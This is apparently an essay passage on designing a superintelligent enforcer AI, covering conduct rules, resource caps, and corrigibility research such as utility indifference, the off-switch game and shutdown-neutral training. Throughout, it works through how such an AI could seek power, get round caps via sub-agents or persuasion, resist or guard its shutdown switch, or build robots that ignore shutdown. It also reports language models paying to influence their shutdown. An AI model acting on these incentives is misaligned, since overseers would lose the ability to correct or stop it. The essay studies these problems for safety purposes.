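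The two views conflict when violating one person's rights would protect many others. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2022) recounts Nozick's example of wronging an innocent person to prevent a mob's rampage, which would violate many rights. *Nozick on Rights*, course notes from Pomona College, describes a sheriff who could execute one innocent person to stop a riot that would kill ten. Someone who wanted to minimize violations would have a strong reason to carry out the execution, but side constraints forbid it.

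An enforcer with an outcome goal is in the sheriff's position, with far more power. If its goal is to minimize wars of conquest, it has a reason to conquer a country that is about to invade two others. If its goal is to minimize unauthorized superintelligences, it could have a reason to build one to stop two others. An enforcer bound by conduct rules would have to find another way to stop the violations or let them happen.

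University of Virginia's *Nozick on Rights* (2019), a set of lecture slides, raises the objection that if we care about a constraint, we should also care about how often people violate it. Nozick answers that nobody should use a person as a tool for other people's purposes. Designers of an enforcer also have a more practical answer. An enforcer can fully obey "never search a home without a warrant" by staying out of homes, and extra robots wouldn't help it obey better. The rule gives it no reason to expand, whereas a goal of minimizing illegal searches everywhere would.

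Conduct rules like this one don't stop plots, so the enforcer also needs duties to act. A duty such as "close a laboratory when a court orders it" gives the enforcer a reason to close that laboratory but no reason to look for others. Designers would have to write a separate rule for inspections, such as "inspect every licensed laboratory twice a year". The number of laboratories would then limit how many inspectors the enforcer could use.

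Rules can also limit whom the enforcer protects. In *Side constraints*, Nozick describes an "ultraminimal state", which keeps nearly all use of force for itself but protects only those who buy its services. An enforcer could serve only the countries that signed a treaty. It would then operate in fewer places, but a virus from a country outside the treaty would still reach the members.

### Conduct rules in today's AI systems

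AI companies already write conduct rules for their models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wanted its models to behave, told them not to adopt goals of their own, including preserving themselves, evading shutdown, gathering computing power or data, and acting as an enforcer of laws or morality. OpenAI also drew the same distinction between an outcome goal and a conduct rule, explaining that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and that it doesn't want its models to pursue it autonomously.

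One part of the 2025 text would be a poor model for an enforcer. It let models consider things like resources and self-preservation when doing so was "strictly instrumental" to following their instructions, and forbade them only as ends in themselves. An enforcer would want cameras only as a means to do its job, so a ban on wanting power as a final goal would hardly restrain it. Another rule in the same document would help more, because it prohibited high-risk activities such as acquiring resources, creating other agents and self-modification unless the model's instructions explicitly authorized them.

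Anthropic gives its Claude models a few absolute rules, which it calls "hard constraints". It says such rules make a model's behavior more predictable and easier to test, but warns that a model can apply them badly in unexpected situations. An enforcer would face many such situations because its opponents would try to create them.

### Absolute rules and small risks

Rules that sound absolute are hard to apply when an action only might break them. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) examines AI systems that follow deontological ethics, which judges actions mainly by duties and prohibitions rather than results. The simplest way to handle risk is to forbid any action that has some chance of causing serious harm, but almost every action does, so the AI could do almost nothing.

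Designers could instead allow actions whose risk is below a threshold, but D'Alessandro points out that any threshold is arbitrary. A threshold also doesn't rank the actions it forbids. Suppose an enforcer may not do anything with more than a 0.1% chance of killing a bystander, and it has two ways to stop a truck carrying a virus. One has a 1% chance of killing a bystander and the other has a 50% chance. The rule forbids both and gives no reason to prefer the first. In its 2025 text, OpenAI told models to default to inaction when two of the text's highest-level principles conflicted. That is sensible for a chatbot, but an enforcer that did nothing would let the truck go.

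A threshold for each action also lets risks add up. If each raid on a laboratory has a one in 10,000 chance of killing an innocent person, every raid is well below the threshold, but the chance of at least one such death over 5,000 raids is about 39%. If the designers instead capped the total risk over the enforcer's lifetime at 1%, it would have to stop after about 100 raids, and plotters could use up those raids by staging false alarms. D'Alessandro notes that philosophers have proposed many ways to combine absolute prohibitions with risk, but none has won wide acceptance.

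The wording of a rule can also turn it back into an outcome goal. A rule such as "ensure that you never search a home without a warrant" covers the enforcer's present and future actions. Several philosophers whom D'Alessandro cites think a person may have to violate a few rights now to avoid violating more later. Suppose the enforcer expects its overseers to update it and the updated version to search homes without warrants. If it counts that version's searches as its own, it has a reason to block the update, perhaps by breaking a smaller rule now.

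On the stricter reading in the Virginia slides, someone must respect a constraint now even if that means violating it many times in the future. Designers would want this reading for an enforcer, so the rule should specify what the enforcer may do now and not require it to "ensure" anything. Even then, a rule against searching homes wouldn't forbid the enforcer from resisting the update by some permitted method.

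### Violations that nobody can answer

An enforcer that waits for a violation can still do a lot of good when the damage is limited. Police who arrest a burglar are too late to stop that burglary but may prevent others. Forethought gives an extreme example where waiting would fail. False vacuum decay, one of the speculative ways a civilization might end the universe, would destroy all particles in a bubble expanding at the speed of light. No warning could travel faster than the bubble, and nobody inside it would survive to punish the violation.

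Forethought adds that even a tiny chance per star system becomes a near certainty across billions of galaxies with millions of star systems each. If there were one billion galaxies with a million systems each, and each system had a one in a billion chance, about a million systems would do it. An enforcer that responded only after the first one would be useless. A superintelligence that seized control of the world would also leave nobody to respond. Engineered pandemics are less extreme, since doctors can still isolate patients and develop vaccines after the first cases, but millions of people might die in the meantime.

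Designers can keep the response rule but prohibit an earlier step. Nuclear inspectors track enriched uranium instead of waiting for an explosion. An enforcer could likewise respond when somebody buys equipment for making a dangerous virus without a license, or connects more than a certain number of AI chips. It would still follow a rule for responding to listed events, without a goal of reducing the number of pandemics to zero.

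The drawback is a broader mandate. For every plotter who wants a DNA machine, there may be thousands of scientists with good reasons to own one, and the enforcer would have power over all of them. The list would also have gaps. If plotters found a method that used none of the listed equipment, an enforcer that followed its rules exactly would let them finish. Its overseers would have to notice the new method and add its equipment to the list, so a strict rule shifts some of the risk from the enforcer's judgment to theirs.

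### Permanent mandates and renewable terms

Any mandate could have a time limit, but the night watchman that Neyman proposes in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* has no end date. Neyman suggests that the world's major powers should be able to change its duties or retire it, but only by consensus. Neyman sees it as a transition, perhaps to a world government that countries form voluntarily, but the night watchman would carry on if that never happened.

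If decisions require consensus, disagreement among the powers keeps a permanent mandate in force but lets a renewable one expire. Suppose there are five powers, and each has an 80% chance of supporting the enforcer in a vote. Ending a permanent mandate would require all five to oppose it, which has a chance of about one in 3,000. Renewing a fixed term would require all five to support it, which has a chance of about 33%. If a majority were enough, the term would be renewed about 94% of the time. These figures assume that the powers decide independently, which allies rarely do.

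OpenAI's 2025 text included a small version of a renewable term for AI agents. Before an agent began complicated work, it and the user had to share an understanding of its scope, including which sub-goals it could pursue and what it could spend. Every scope needed a shutdown timer. When the timer ran out, the agent would stop until somebody confirmed a new scope. In one example, the assistant asks a user to approve a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit for booking a business trip to London.

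When an enforcer's term runs out, the world may have no protection, and plotters will have known the date for years. That is more serious than the end of that timer, which only leaves someone to book their own hotel. A commenter on Neyman's post made the related point that a negotiated exit from the arrangement depends heavily on what happens if the negotiations fail. A country that expected to do well without an enforcer could demand concessions for its vote to renew. The powers could weaken that threat by agreeing that an enforcer whose term isn't renewed would lose its robots but keep its inspectors.

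Forethought suggests ending the mandate when certain conditions are met instead of on a fixed date. Its nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once settlers had reached every reachable star system, and ideally once the expansion of the universe had carried the galaxies too far apart to affect each other. A disaster in one galaxy would then be unable to spread to others. Most lives might come after that point, in which case only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. Forethought acknowledges that this would not prevent a galaxy's inhabitants from creating enormous suffering there.

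On Earth, a comparable condition might be that doctors can stop any new virus within a week. It fits the mandate's purpose better than an end date does, but somebody has to decide when the world has met it. An enforcer that wanted to continue could always point to a virus that might be harder to stop.

### An enforcer that looks past its term

A time limit restrains an enforcer only if the enforcer doesn't care what happens afterward. An enforcer whose goal is that no pandemic ever starts has a reason to gather power before its term ends, so that it can win a renewal, build a successor, or wreck every laboratory that might be dangerous after it is gone.

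The resource model shows a less obvious version of the problem. If an enforcer pays once for each unit, its best size grows with the square root of the time it expects to serve. With the same figures as before (a cost of 1 per unit, a loss of 10,000 per violation and a 1% yearly risk), the best size for a century in office was 99 units. Suppose the overseers instead give it five-year terms, each renewed with probability p. It can then expect to serve 5 / (1 − p) years in total.

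| Chance of each renewal | Expected years in office | Best size if it cares about later terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 21 units |
| 50% | 10 | 31 units |
| 90% | 50 | 70 units |
| 95% | 100 | 99 units |
| 99% | 500 | 223 units |

An enforcer that cares only about its current term would choose 21 units whatever its chance of renewal. One that also cares about later terms, and is 95% sure of getting each one, would choose the same size as an enforcer with a century-long mandate. Doing its job well would make renewal more likely, so the fixed term would restrain this second enforcer less.

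An enforcer that cares only about violations before December 31 would also ignore plots set to succeed later, and it would accept a deal in which plotters agree to wait until January. Designers could partly fix this with conduct rules, such as requiring the enforcer to hand all its evidence to its successor and banning it from making deals with plotters. They would also need to know that the enforcer really was indifferent to later terms, but, as Carlsmith noted about short-term objectives, current training methods don't let developers choose an AI's objectives directly.

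### Separate enforcers for separate dangers

Overseers can also divide the mandate among several AI systems. Neyman suggests that one could protect against biological threats, another could stop people from deploying unsafe AI systems, and a third could negotiate between countries to prevent wars. The biological enforcer would then not need the negotiator's diplomatic secrets, and no single system would hold every kind of power.

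Some of the equipment would be useful to more than one enforcer, though. Electricity records can reveal a hidden data center or a hidden laboratory. If 99 units of resources in the model work equally well against two threats, one enforcer needs 99 units to cut both risks by a factor of 100, while two enforcers that don't share need 198. Sharing would save 99 units but give each enforcer access to what the other knows. Separate mandates also leave gaps. If a plotter uses an illegal AI to design a virus, that breaks two prohibitions, and each enforcer might leave the case to the other.

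Each enforcer's outcome goal would still give it all the same reasons to expand, including worry about the other enforcers. The biological enforcer depends on computers, so it might see an AI enforcer with power over every chip as a threat to its work.

Whether the enforcers should share a design is a separate choice. Forethought points out that a bug in identical enforcers would be in every colony, but that using more designs raises the chance that at least one is flawed. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a serious hidden flaw. If ten enforcers share one design, there is a 1% chance that all ten are flawed. If they have independent designs, there is almost no chance that all ten are flawed, but about a 9.6% chance that at least one is.

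A single design is safer if a flaw would let somebody destroy the universe, because one failure is enough. Different designs are safer if a flaw would make an enforcer seize power, because nine sound enforcers might be able to stop the tenth. Most mandates involve both dangers, and no number of designs is best for both.

### National enforcers that watch each other

If the United States and China can't agree on one system they both trust, Neyman suggests that each could build its own. The Chinese night watchman might oversee the United States and its allies, and the American one the rest of the world. Neither would have a decisive strategic advantage over the other, and Tarsney's work suggests that power-seeking is less predictable when no agent can get close to absolute power.

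Neyman leaves open what happens when the two watchmen disagree. The American watchman might want to stop China from invading Taiwan, and the Chinese one might want to block that intervention. If each needs the other's permission to act, neither can protect Taiwan. If each can act alone, a dispute between governments could become a fight between two superintelligences. Each also has a reason to build up its forces for that fight, so the rivalry could increase their total footprint even while it kept either one from dominating.

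The arrangement would probably work best for prohibitions that both governments want, such as a ban on engineered pandemics, because neither watchman has much reason to protect a terrorist's laboratory from the other.

### Deciding, checking and acting

Neyman's third idea is modeled on the separation of powers in the US government. One system would decide what to do, a second would check that the decision was within the night watchman's mandate, and a third would carry it out.

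Requiring three approvers to agree makes both abuse and legitimate action harder. Suppose each approver wrongly accepts an abusive plan one time in 100 and wrongly refuses a justified plan one time in 20. If their mistakes are independent, an abusive plan gets past all three one time in a million, and about 14% of justified plans fail. Designers could let human overseers review the refusals, but that takes time the enforcer may not have.

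The mistakes would not be independent if all three systems were copies of one model, since copies tend to overstep on the same tasks. Systems from different developers might differ more, but they could still collude. In the Consensus-1 story, two of the rival AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2, colluded to negotiate the secret clause in Consensus-1's mandate.

A checker also needs a lot of data. To check whether a raid is within the mandate, it may need to see the messages and photographs that led to the suspicion, so a second system would hold people's private data. Kanchi's checker needed very little data, but that is also why it missed lies.

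### Caps on chips, money and force

The authorities could limit the enforcer's size directly by capping it at 50,000 chips, 100,000 cameras, 2,000 robots and a yearly budget. Inspectors could check all of these without knowing anything about its goals. The 2025 *Model Spec* suggested something similar for agents, with a structured record of each agent's allowed tools, deadline and maximum cost, so that a computer platform could enforce and audit the limits. If an agent couldn't finish within its scope, OpenAI wanted it to tell the user and ask for approval, even when exceeding the scope seemed to be in the user's interest.

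To set the caps, the authorities would have to guess how much the enforcer needs to do its job. If they guess too low, plots succeed, and if they guess too high, the enforcer can hold a surplus without breaking any rule.

Caps on equipment also don't limit how much work the equipment can do. If better algorithms doubled what a chip could do every year, after ten years 50,000 chips would do as much work as about 50 million did at the start. Neyman's night watchman would have a duty to find such improvements. An enforcer that earned 10% a year and reinvested all of it would have more than 100 times its original funds after 50 years, so a cap on funds should cover everything it holds, not only what the authorities give it.

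Designers might instead try to cap the enforcer's abilities, making it excellent at biology but poor at persuasion. Arbital warns that particular abilities often come from more general ones. An artificial general intelligence has no separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so designers can't simply set the two at different levels. An enforcer that can predict what a plotter will do next can probably also predict how a minister will vote.

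### Evasion through other agents

An enforcer can respect its caps and still expand through others. When Mickey tries to destroy the broomstick, it repairs itself and builds other agents that keep pouring water. An enforcer allowed to own 100,000 cameras could build a second AI that has no cap, or buy the pictures from a security company's ten million cameras.

Under the 2025 text, an OpenAI agent that delegated work had to make sure that its sub-agents and any third parties kept to the same scope and obeyed orders to stop. An enforcer's cap would have to apply to the group's total. If each of 1,000 sub-agents could have 100,000 cameras, the group could have 100 million. The cap would also have to cover everything the enforcer can use, since it could rent almost anything it was barred from owning.

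OpenAI replaced that text in October 2026 with a version built around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimizing harm, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found a new note that models should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. He also noticed that OpenAI had moved its rule about controlling side effects from the root level, which nobody can override, to a level where users can override it. An enforcer under that rule would limit its side effects only as long as the people operating it wanted it to.

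A ban on indirect action is hard to apply to an enforcer, because its job includes warning governments about plots, and those warnings will affect what they do. Suppose it reports 40 real plots in a year and describes the most frightening ones in the most detail. A parliament might respond by putting cameras on every street and giving the enforcer access to them. The enforcer would not have lied, and it would not have broken any cap, because the government owns the cameras and chose to install them.

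D'Alessandro describes how an AI with strict moral rules might gain power through persuasion. Honest persuasion is acceptable on almost any moral view, and the AI might need to convince only a small group of leaders, who could then persuade or coerce everybody else. It is hard to distinguish persuasion from manipulation when an AI is persuasive enough to succeed without deceiving anyone. He adds that an AI might acquire a large share of the world's resources by permitted means and refuse to sell them at affordable prices. An enforcer could similarly buy every DNA machine on the market without using force.

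The same influence could lead the authorities to raise the cap itself. They would judge whether 100,000 cameras were enough based mostly on what the enforcer told them about plots it had missed. They could reduce its influence by giving the decision to a separate body with its own inspectors, and by making any emergency increase expire after 30 days unless that body approved it again. They could also have the enforcer report what it finds without recommending a remedy. Each of these measures has a drawback when the enforcer is right about the danger, because it might see the need for more cameras months before anybody else does.

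### An agent with no use for outside power

Caps would matter less if the AI had no reason to seek power. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents a theoretical design for such an agent, called BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1.

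BoMAI chooses its actions only for the reward in the current episode. The episode ends automatically before the door opens, and BoMAI gets zero reward for any time left over. If it persuaded the operator to go outside and seize power on its behalf, the operator could not do so until the door opened, and by then the episode's rewards would be final. Power over the outside world therefore could not increase the reward BoMAI is acting for.

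The agent also has to believe this. It might suspect that its reward is really the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could alter after leaving the room. Cohen and colleagues therefore made the agent favor explanations of its rewards that need little memory during an episode. They assumed that tracking both the room and the outside world takes more memory than tracking the room alone. If that is right, the agent will probably end up with beliefs that give it no reason to interfere outside. They also proved that it would eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes while it learns.

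The result is an exception to instrumental convergence, but engineers cannot build BoMAI because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. The guarantee also covers only its long-run behavior, so its early episodes might be different. Cohen and colleagues hoped the design would carry over to practical systems, which would need their own analysis.

The isolation that makes BoMAI safe would prevent an enforcer from doing its job. An enforcer has to watch the outside world while it works, and sometimes cut off a laboratory's electricity within minutes. Its success also depends on what happens outside. If designers gave BoMAI a live camera feed and control of a switch, it could affect the outside world before its rewards were final, so gaining power there would again help it earn reward.

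BoMAI might still make a good analyst. Operators could bring a laboratory's records into the room, ask whether the police should raid it, and leave to act on the answer. They would have to reward the answer before anybody had visited the laboratory, so the agent would do best by making a convincing case, whether or not it was true. Cohen and colleagues think operators could manage this kind of deception, because they can learn from a faulty answer and, when they get the next answer, use another episode to ask for the best argument against it. That works for questions people can come back to, such as how to treat a disease, but the police might raid an innocent laboratory before anyone discovered the mistake.

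## Could an enforcer accept correction or shutdown without failing?

When overseers do discover a mistake, such as a raid on an innocent laboratory, they need to be able to correct the enforcer or switch it off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system that allows this "corrigible" and lists what it must do. It must at least tolerate its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably help them. It must not deceive or manipulate them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the system should repair it or report the damage. Any new systems it builds must also accept correction.

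People can switch off most software because it has no way to stop them. A powerful enforcer might be able to resist shutdown, and its mandate gives it a reason to do so.

### A reason to guard the switch from everyone

Suppose an enforcer has to prevent engineered pandemics, cares about nothing else, and has a single off switch. Over the rest of its mandate, the chance of a pandemic is 1% if it stays on and 30% if somebody switches it off, so a shutdown would lower its chance of success by 29 percentage points. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody will press the switch, the risk of a shutdown lowers its overall chance of success by 2.9 points. It then has a reason to take any step that puts the switch out of reach and lowers its chance of success by less than that.

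People who want to release a virus have the most to gain from shutting the enforcer down. They might steal the switch, bribe a technician or forge an order from the overseers, and the designers would want the enforcer to guard against all of this. But a shutdown leaves the world without an enforcer whoever orders it, so an enforcer that considers only the chance of a pandemic also has a reason to guard the switch from its overseers. Plotters can blackmail the overseers, and an election can replace them with people who dislike the treaty.

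If an enforcer's mandate lists only prohibitions, some of the overseers' best reasons for shutting it down wouldn't affect its calculation. For example, the overseers might find its cameras intolerable.

Designers could penalize the enforcer for blocking its shutdown switch or deceiving its overseers. Soares and colleagues thought this approach generally unsatisfactory, because an agent that still gains from manipulating people has a reason to search for methods the penalty doesn't cover. They compared it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil. They wanted an agent with no incentive to manipulate people to begin with.

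### Compensation for shutdown

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of betrayal. The AI would have a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion.

Soares and colleagues modeled an agent with an off switch. The agent acts once, somebody presses the switch or doesn't, and then the agent acts again. One utility function, U_N, scores its normal work, and another, U_S, rewards it for shutting down. Designers might apply U_N if nobody presses the switch and U_S if somebody does, but this works only if the agent values the two outcomes equally. In the example, normal work is worth 0.99 to the enforcer. If a completed shutdown is worth 0.7, the enforcer will try to keep people away from the switch. If a shutdown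 is worth 1, it will try to get somebody to press the switch, perhaps by doing something alarming on purpose.

No fixed value would stay right for long, because news of a plot might lower the value of normal work to 0.8. Soares and colleagues therefore added a compensating term f, which depends on the agent's first action a:

U = U_N if nobody presses the switch

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

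The first part of f gives the agent what it would have expected if nobody had pressed the switch, and the second part subtracts what it expects to gain from shutting down. The agent expects the same total in both cases, so it gains nothing by making a shutdown more or less likely. Once somebody presses the switch, f no longer depends on what the agent does next, so its best remaining option is to shut down.

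This solves the basic conflict, but the agent has no reason to make the systems it builds obey a shutdown command. An enforcer building patrol robots could leave out the code that makes them stop on command, which would save a little computing power and raise its chance of success from 99% to 99.001%. U_S is 1 if everything shuts down and 0 if the robots keep going.

| Robots | Expected U_N if nobody presses | U_S if somebody presses | f | Total if somebody presses |
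|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey a shutdown | 0.99 | 1 | −0.01 | 0.99 |
| Ignore a shutdown | 0.99001 | 0 | 0.99001 | 0.99001 |

The compensation rises to cover whatever the agent loses by building disobedient robots, so it builds them if it gains anything by doing so. Soares and colleagues proved that this happens no matter how small the gain or how great the loss of control.

An indifferent enforcer wouldn't protect its switch from thieves either. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent chooses its first action exactly as if it believed that nobody would ever press the switch. It would therefore ignore the 30% risk after a shutdown, which is the only reason to guard the switch. Plotters could steal the switch, turn the enforcer off and then release their virus, and it would have no reason to use any resources to prevent the theft. It also wouldn't prepare for its own absence, for example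 by training human inspectors or giving them its evidence.

Other work finds similar gaps. *Human Control* (2023) points out that indifferent agents don't prepare for a possible shutdown order, and that the method requires an agent that can still obey whatever it did earlier. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a naive version of the method that compensates the AI only once it reaches a state where somebody can press the off switch. The AI may then avoid such states, or take the switch apart because the hardware would be slightly more useful elsewhere.

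Indifference can also lead an agent to switch itself off. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 points on average. Suppose the agent first builds a small arm that presses its own off switch whenever the coin lands tails. The agent considers only the cases in which the switch isn't pressed, which are now all heads, so it values this plan at 10 points. Similarly, an enforcer could raise its expected score from 0.99 to nearly 1 by building a device that shuts it down whenever a plot is about to succeed, which is just when the world needs it. Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this flaw, but that the problem with the robots looked harder.

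An enforcer's designers need it to do more than be indifferent to correction or shutdown. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as an AI that wants to preserve the switch used for this, but doesn't want to prevent or cause its use. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) proposes a safety layer under which an agent would not resist changes by authorized parties. Whether an enforcer accepted correction would then depend almost entirely on how it decides who is authorized.

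The designers also have to specify what counts as shutting down. Soares and colleagues ask whether an AI that is halfway through constructing a building should drop its machinery at once, which could endanger people nearby, or stay partly active for days to take the building apart. Similarly, an enforcer might be storing confiscated viruses when it was told to shut down, and would need to keep the freezers running until somebody collected the viruses. An enforcer trying to stay on could keep finding duties like this to delay its shutdown.

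### Deference that comes from doubt

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a model in which an AI has a positive reason to accept shutdown. A robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. A perfectly rational person stops only harmful actions, so the robot never does worse by waiting.

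An enforcer with this kind of doubt might be planning to raid a laboratory. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the raid would benefit the public by 10 points and a 20% chance that it would harm the public by 20.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Raid without asking | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Ask overseers who never make mistakes | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| Ask overseers who are wrong with probability e | 8 − 12e |

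Asking is best as long as the overseers are wrong less than a third of the time. By contrast, an enforcer with a fixed list of prohibitions is certain that stopping this laboratory is worth 10 points. Raiding without asking is then worth 10, and asking is worth 10 × (1 − e), where e is the chance that the overseers are wrong, so any chance of a mistake is a reason not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that a robot certain of what the person wants will wait only if the person is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise concludes that uncertainty is necessary to keep a robot from disabling its switch when the human isn't fully rational.

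An AI is sometimes right to be certain of its own judgment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. An enforcer that knows far more biology than any minister might regard its overseers much as the car should regard the toddler.

An enforcer that is sure of its goal can still benefit from overseers who know facts it doesn't, but an enforcer with worldwide surveillance will usually know more than they do. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an AI may have a reason to disable its off switch when the person overseeing it sees only part of the situation, even if that person is perfectly rational. For example, an enforcer that has read a plotter's messages could reason that its overseers would call off the raid only because they haven't seen them. Sharing the messages with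 the overseers would help, but would spread private data to more people.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an AI might not value learning what people want, or might doubt that waiting would reveal their actual preferences.

In a newer reply to claims that shutdown is difficult, Thorstad compares an AI with his dog, who likes to eat disgusting things on walks but drops them when told to. He argues that an AI could likewise prefer to stay on and still prefer to shut down when asked. The request is also evidence of danger, because people who urgently ask an AI to stop probably think something terrible will happen if it continues, so an AI that cares about people should worry too.

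Whether the enforcer should obey a shutdown order depends on how likely it thinks it is to have a serious hidden fault. Suppose such a fault would raise the risk of a pandemic to 60% if the enforcer stayed on, while shutting down would leave the risk at 30%. It should then comply only if it thinks the chance of a fault is above about 49%. If overseers who order a shutdown are right about a fault 80% of the time, and one order in ten is forged, the chance of a fault is 72% and the enforcer complies. If half the orders are forged, the chance falls to 40% and it resists. Plotters could thus make the enforcer ignore its real overseers by sending it enough fake orders. Thorstad's argument also concerns AIs that are about to cause an existential catastrophe, so it gives a mandate-only enforcer no reason to obey people who want their privacy back.

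Designers could make the enforcer uncertain about its goal by telling it to do what its overseers meant by the list, rather than follow the list literally. An order to stop would then be evidence about what they meant. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot has less reason to wait for a human's decision as it becomes less uncertain, and an enforcer would learn a great deal about its overseers over several decades. The goal would also be broader than the list, since people want many things besides an absence of pandemics. Soares and colleagues warn that an AI can be uncertain about the wrong things. For example, an AI that wants to maximize people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

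### No preference about when to stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley took another approach. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) presents three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, even when this means giving up something they value. Thornley's solution is to drop the assumption that an agent can compare every pair of outcomes. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, where a run is everything that happens until shutdown. Such an agent can prefer one five-year run to another, but has no preference between a five-year run and a ten-year run, however good or bad either is.

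Thornley proved that, together with some other conditions, this produces an agent that maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each run length is. Suppose such an enforcer could bribe an official who wants to shut it down. The bribe would raise the chance of a ten-year run instead of a five-year one, but it wouldn't make either run better. The enforcer ignores the change in likelihood and could use the money in either run, so it doesn't pay.

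In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested a way to train agents to accept shutdown. Their reward shrinks when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length, so the agent learns to vary the length at random. In simulated grids, agents collected coins and could press a button that delayed the end of the game. The researchers scored each agent on how evenly it spread its choices across run lengths, and on the share of available coins it collected given the length of its run. On the coin measure, agents trained with the new reward scored 11% higher than agents trained with a more conventional reward under one learning algorithm, and 18% higher under another.

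They also trained two language models and then gave them a new kind of situation where they could pay to influence when a shutdown happened. The average probability of paying fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which paying was the model's most likely choice fell from 0.59 to 0.01 for Qwen and from 0.53 to zero for Llama. These are large drops, but an enforcer that still paid to influence its shutdown 30% of the time would not be safe to rely on.

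Thorstad objects that this method carries a "safety tax", a loss of performance in return for safety. In one of his examples, the game lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses the button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects more coins. The new agent picks each length half the time, and would do so even if the longer game offered a thousand coins. The coin score doesn't show this loss because it compares the agent only with the best possible result for the same length. An enforcer that chose equally often between staying on and letting itself shut down would face an average pandemic risk of 15.5%, compared with 1% if it always stayed on.

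Designers may accept that drawback so that the enforcer doesn't fight its overseers. But the enforcer would also be neutral about plotters pressing the switch, so people would have to guard the switch themselves. If designers counted only authorized shutdowns as the end of a run, the enforcer would again resist unauthorized ones and have to judge which were authorized. Even a neutral enforcer might build a second enforcer with no switch if that made pandemics less likely in runs of every length.

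### Obedience ranked above the mandate

Designers could rank shutdown above the mandate instead of balancing the two. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an AI five goals in order of importance: wait for human approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, have little impact, and do the assigned task. Nayebi shows that no single reward that an agent adds up over time can meet all of the conditions set by Soares and colleagues in every environment of a broad class. The five goals avoid this problem because each has a weight large enough that the lower ones can't outweigh it. If the task is worth between −1 and 1, and the smallest impact that matters scores −0.1, weights of 34, 30, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. The agent then loses 68 points by acting without approval, while the task can change its score by at most 2.

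Nayebi proved that an AI with these goals would always wait for approval, leave its off switch working and tell the truth, even when it and its overseers see different parts of the situation. This guarantee holds even if the overseers make bad decisions, but the proof that people benefit assumes that the overseers shut the AI down whenever its action looks harmful on balance.

For an enforcer, the top goal means asking before every action. One that makes a million decisions a day would need about 2,100 people to approve them, each taking one decision a minute for eight hours. Its designers could let overseers approve whole categories of action in advance, but then its restraint would depend on how broadly they worded those approvals. The fourth goal has the problem described earlier for impact penalties, because stopping a superintelligence has a large impact. The second goal has a similar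 flaw, because Nayebi measures changes to the switch against what would happen if the AI did nothing. An enforcer would therefore be penalized for stopping a thief from breaking the switch. A thief who wanted to use the switch would leave it working, so the goal would give the enforcer no reason to interfere.

Nayebi also allowed for imperfect training by setting an upper limit on how often an AI with slightly wrong goals would break the rules. The limit grows with time, and with a discount rate of 0.99 per round, it multiplies the size of the errors by about 170 after 100 rounds and by about 2.3 million after 1,000. Over decades of decisions, the errors would have to be almost zero for the limit to be useful.

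If plotters alter the enforcer's code, overseers can't rely on a general method to tell whether the altered system will ever misbehave, because no such method works for arbitrary systems. Nayebi derived this result from the halting problem, a limit on what computers can decide. Overseers can feasibly check a fixed number of future steps, so they could inspect the enforcer repeatedly and treat each approval as temporary. Nayebi doesn't offer the design as a ready-made solution for current language models.

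Obedience could also be the enforcer's only goal. Its overseers would give it the list of prohibitions as a standing order, and it would stop enforcing them when told to, because it would have no other goal to protect. It would also protect its switch from thieves, because a stolen switch would prevent it from following its overseers' real wishes. This fits an enforcer better than indifference does. But an agent that wants its overseers to remain able to correct it has an outcome goal of its own. Soares and colleagues noted that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behavior no matter what might use up resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. An enforcer might similarly watch its overseers constantly so that nobody could kidnap them. Clark (2026) adds in *The Veto Variable* that an agent whose final goal is obedience inherits the errors of the people it obeys.

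### Managing the people who hold the switch

Clark's main argument is that human override is a cost for almost any goal. It applies to an agent that considers its goal settled and doesn't expect people's interventions to correct any mistake. Let v be the chance that people intervene and L the loss if they do. The agent then expects to lose

d = v × L

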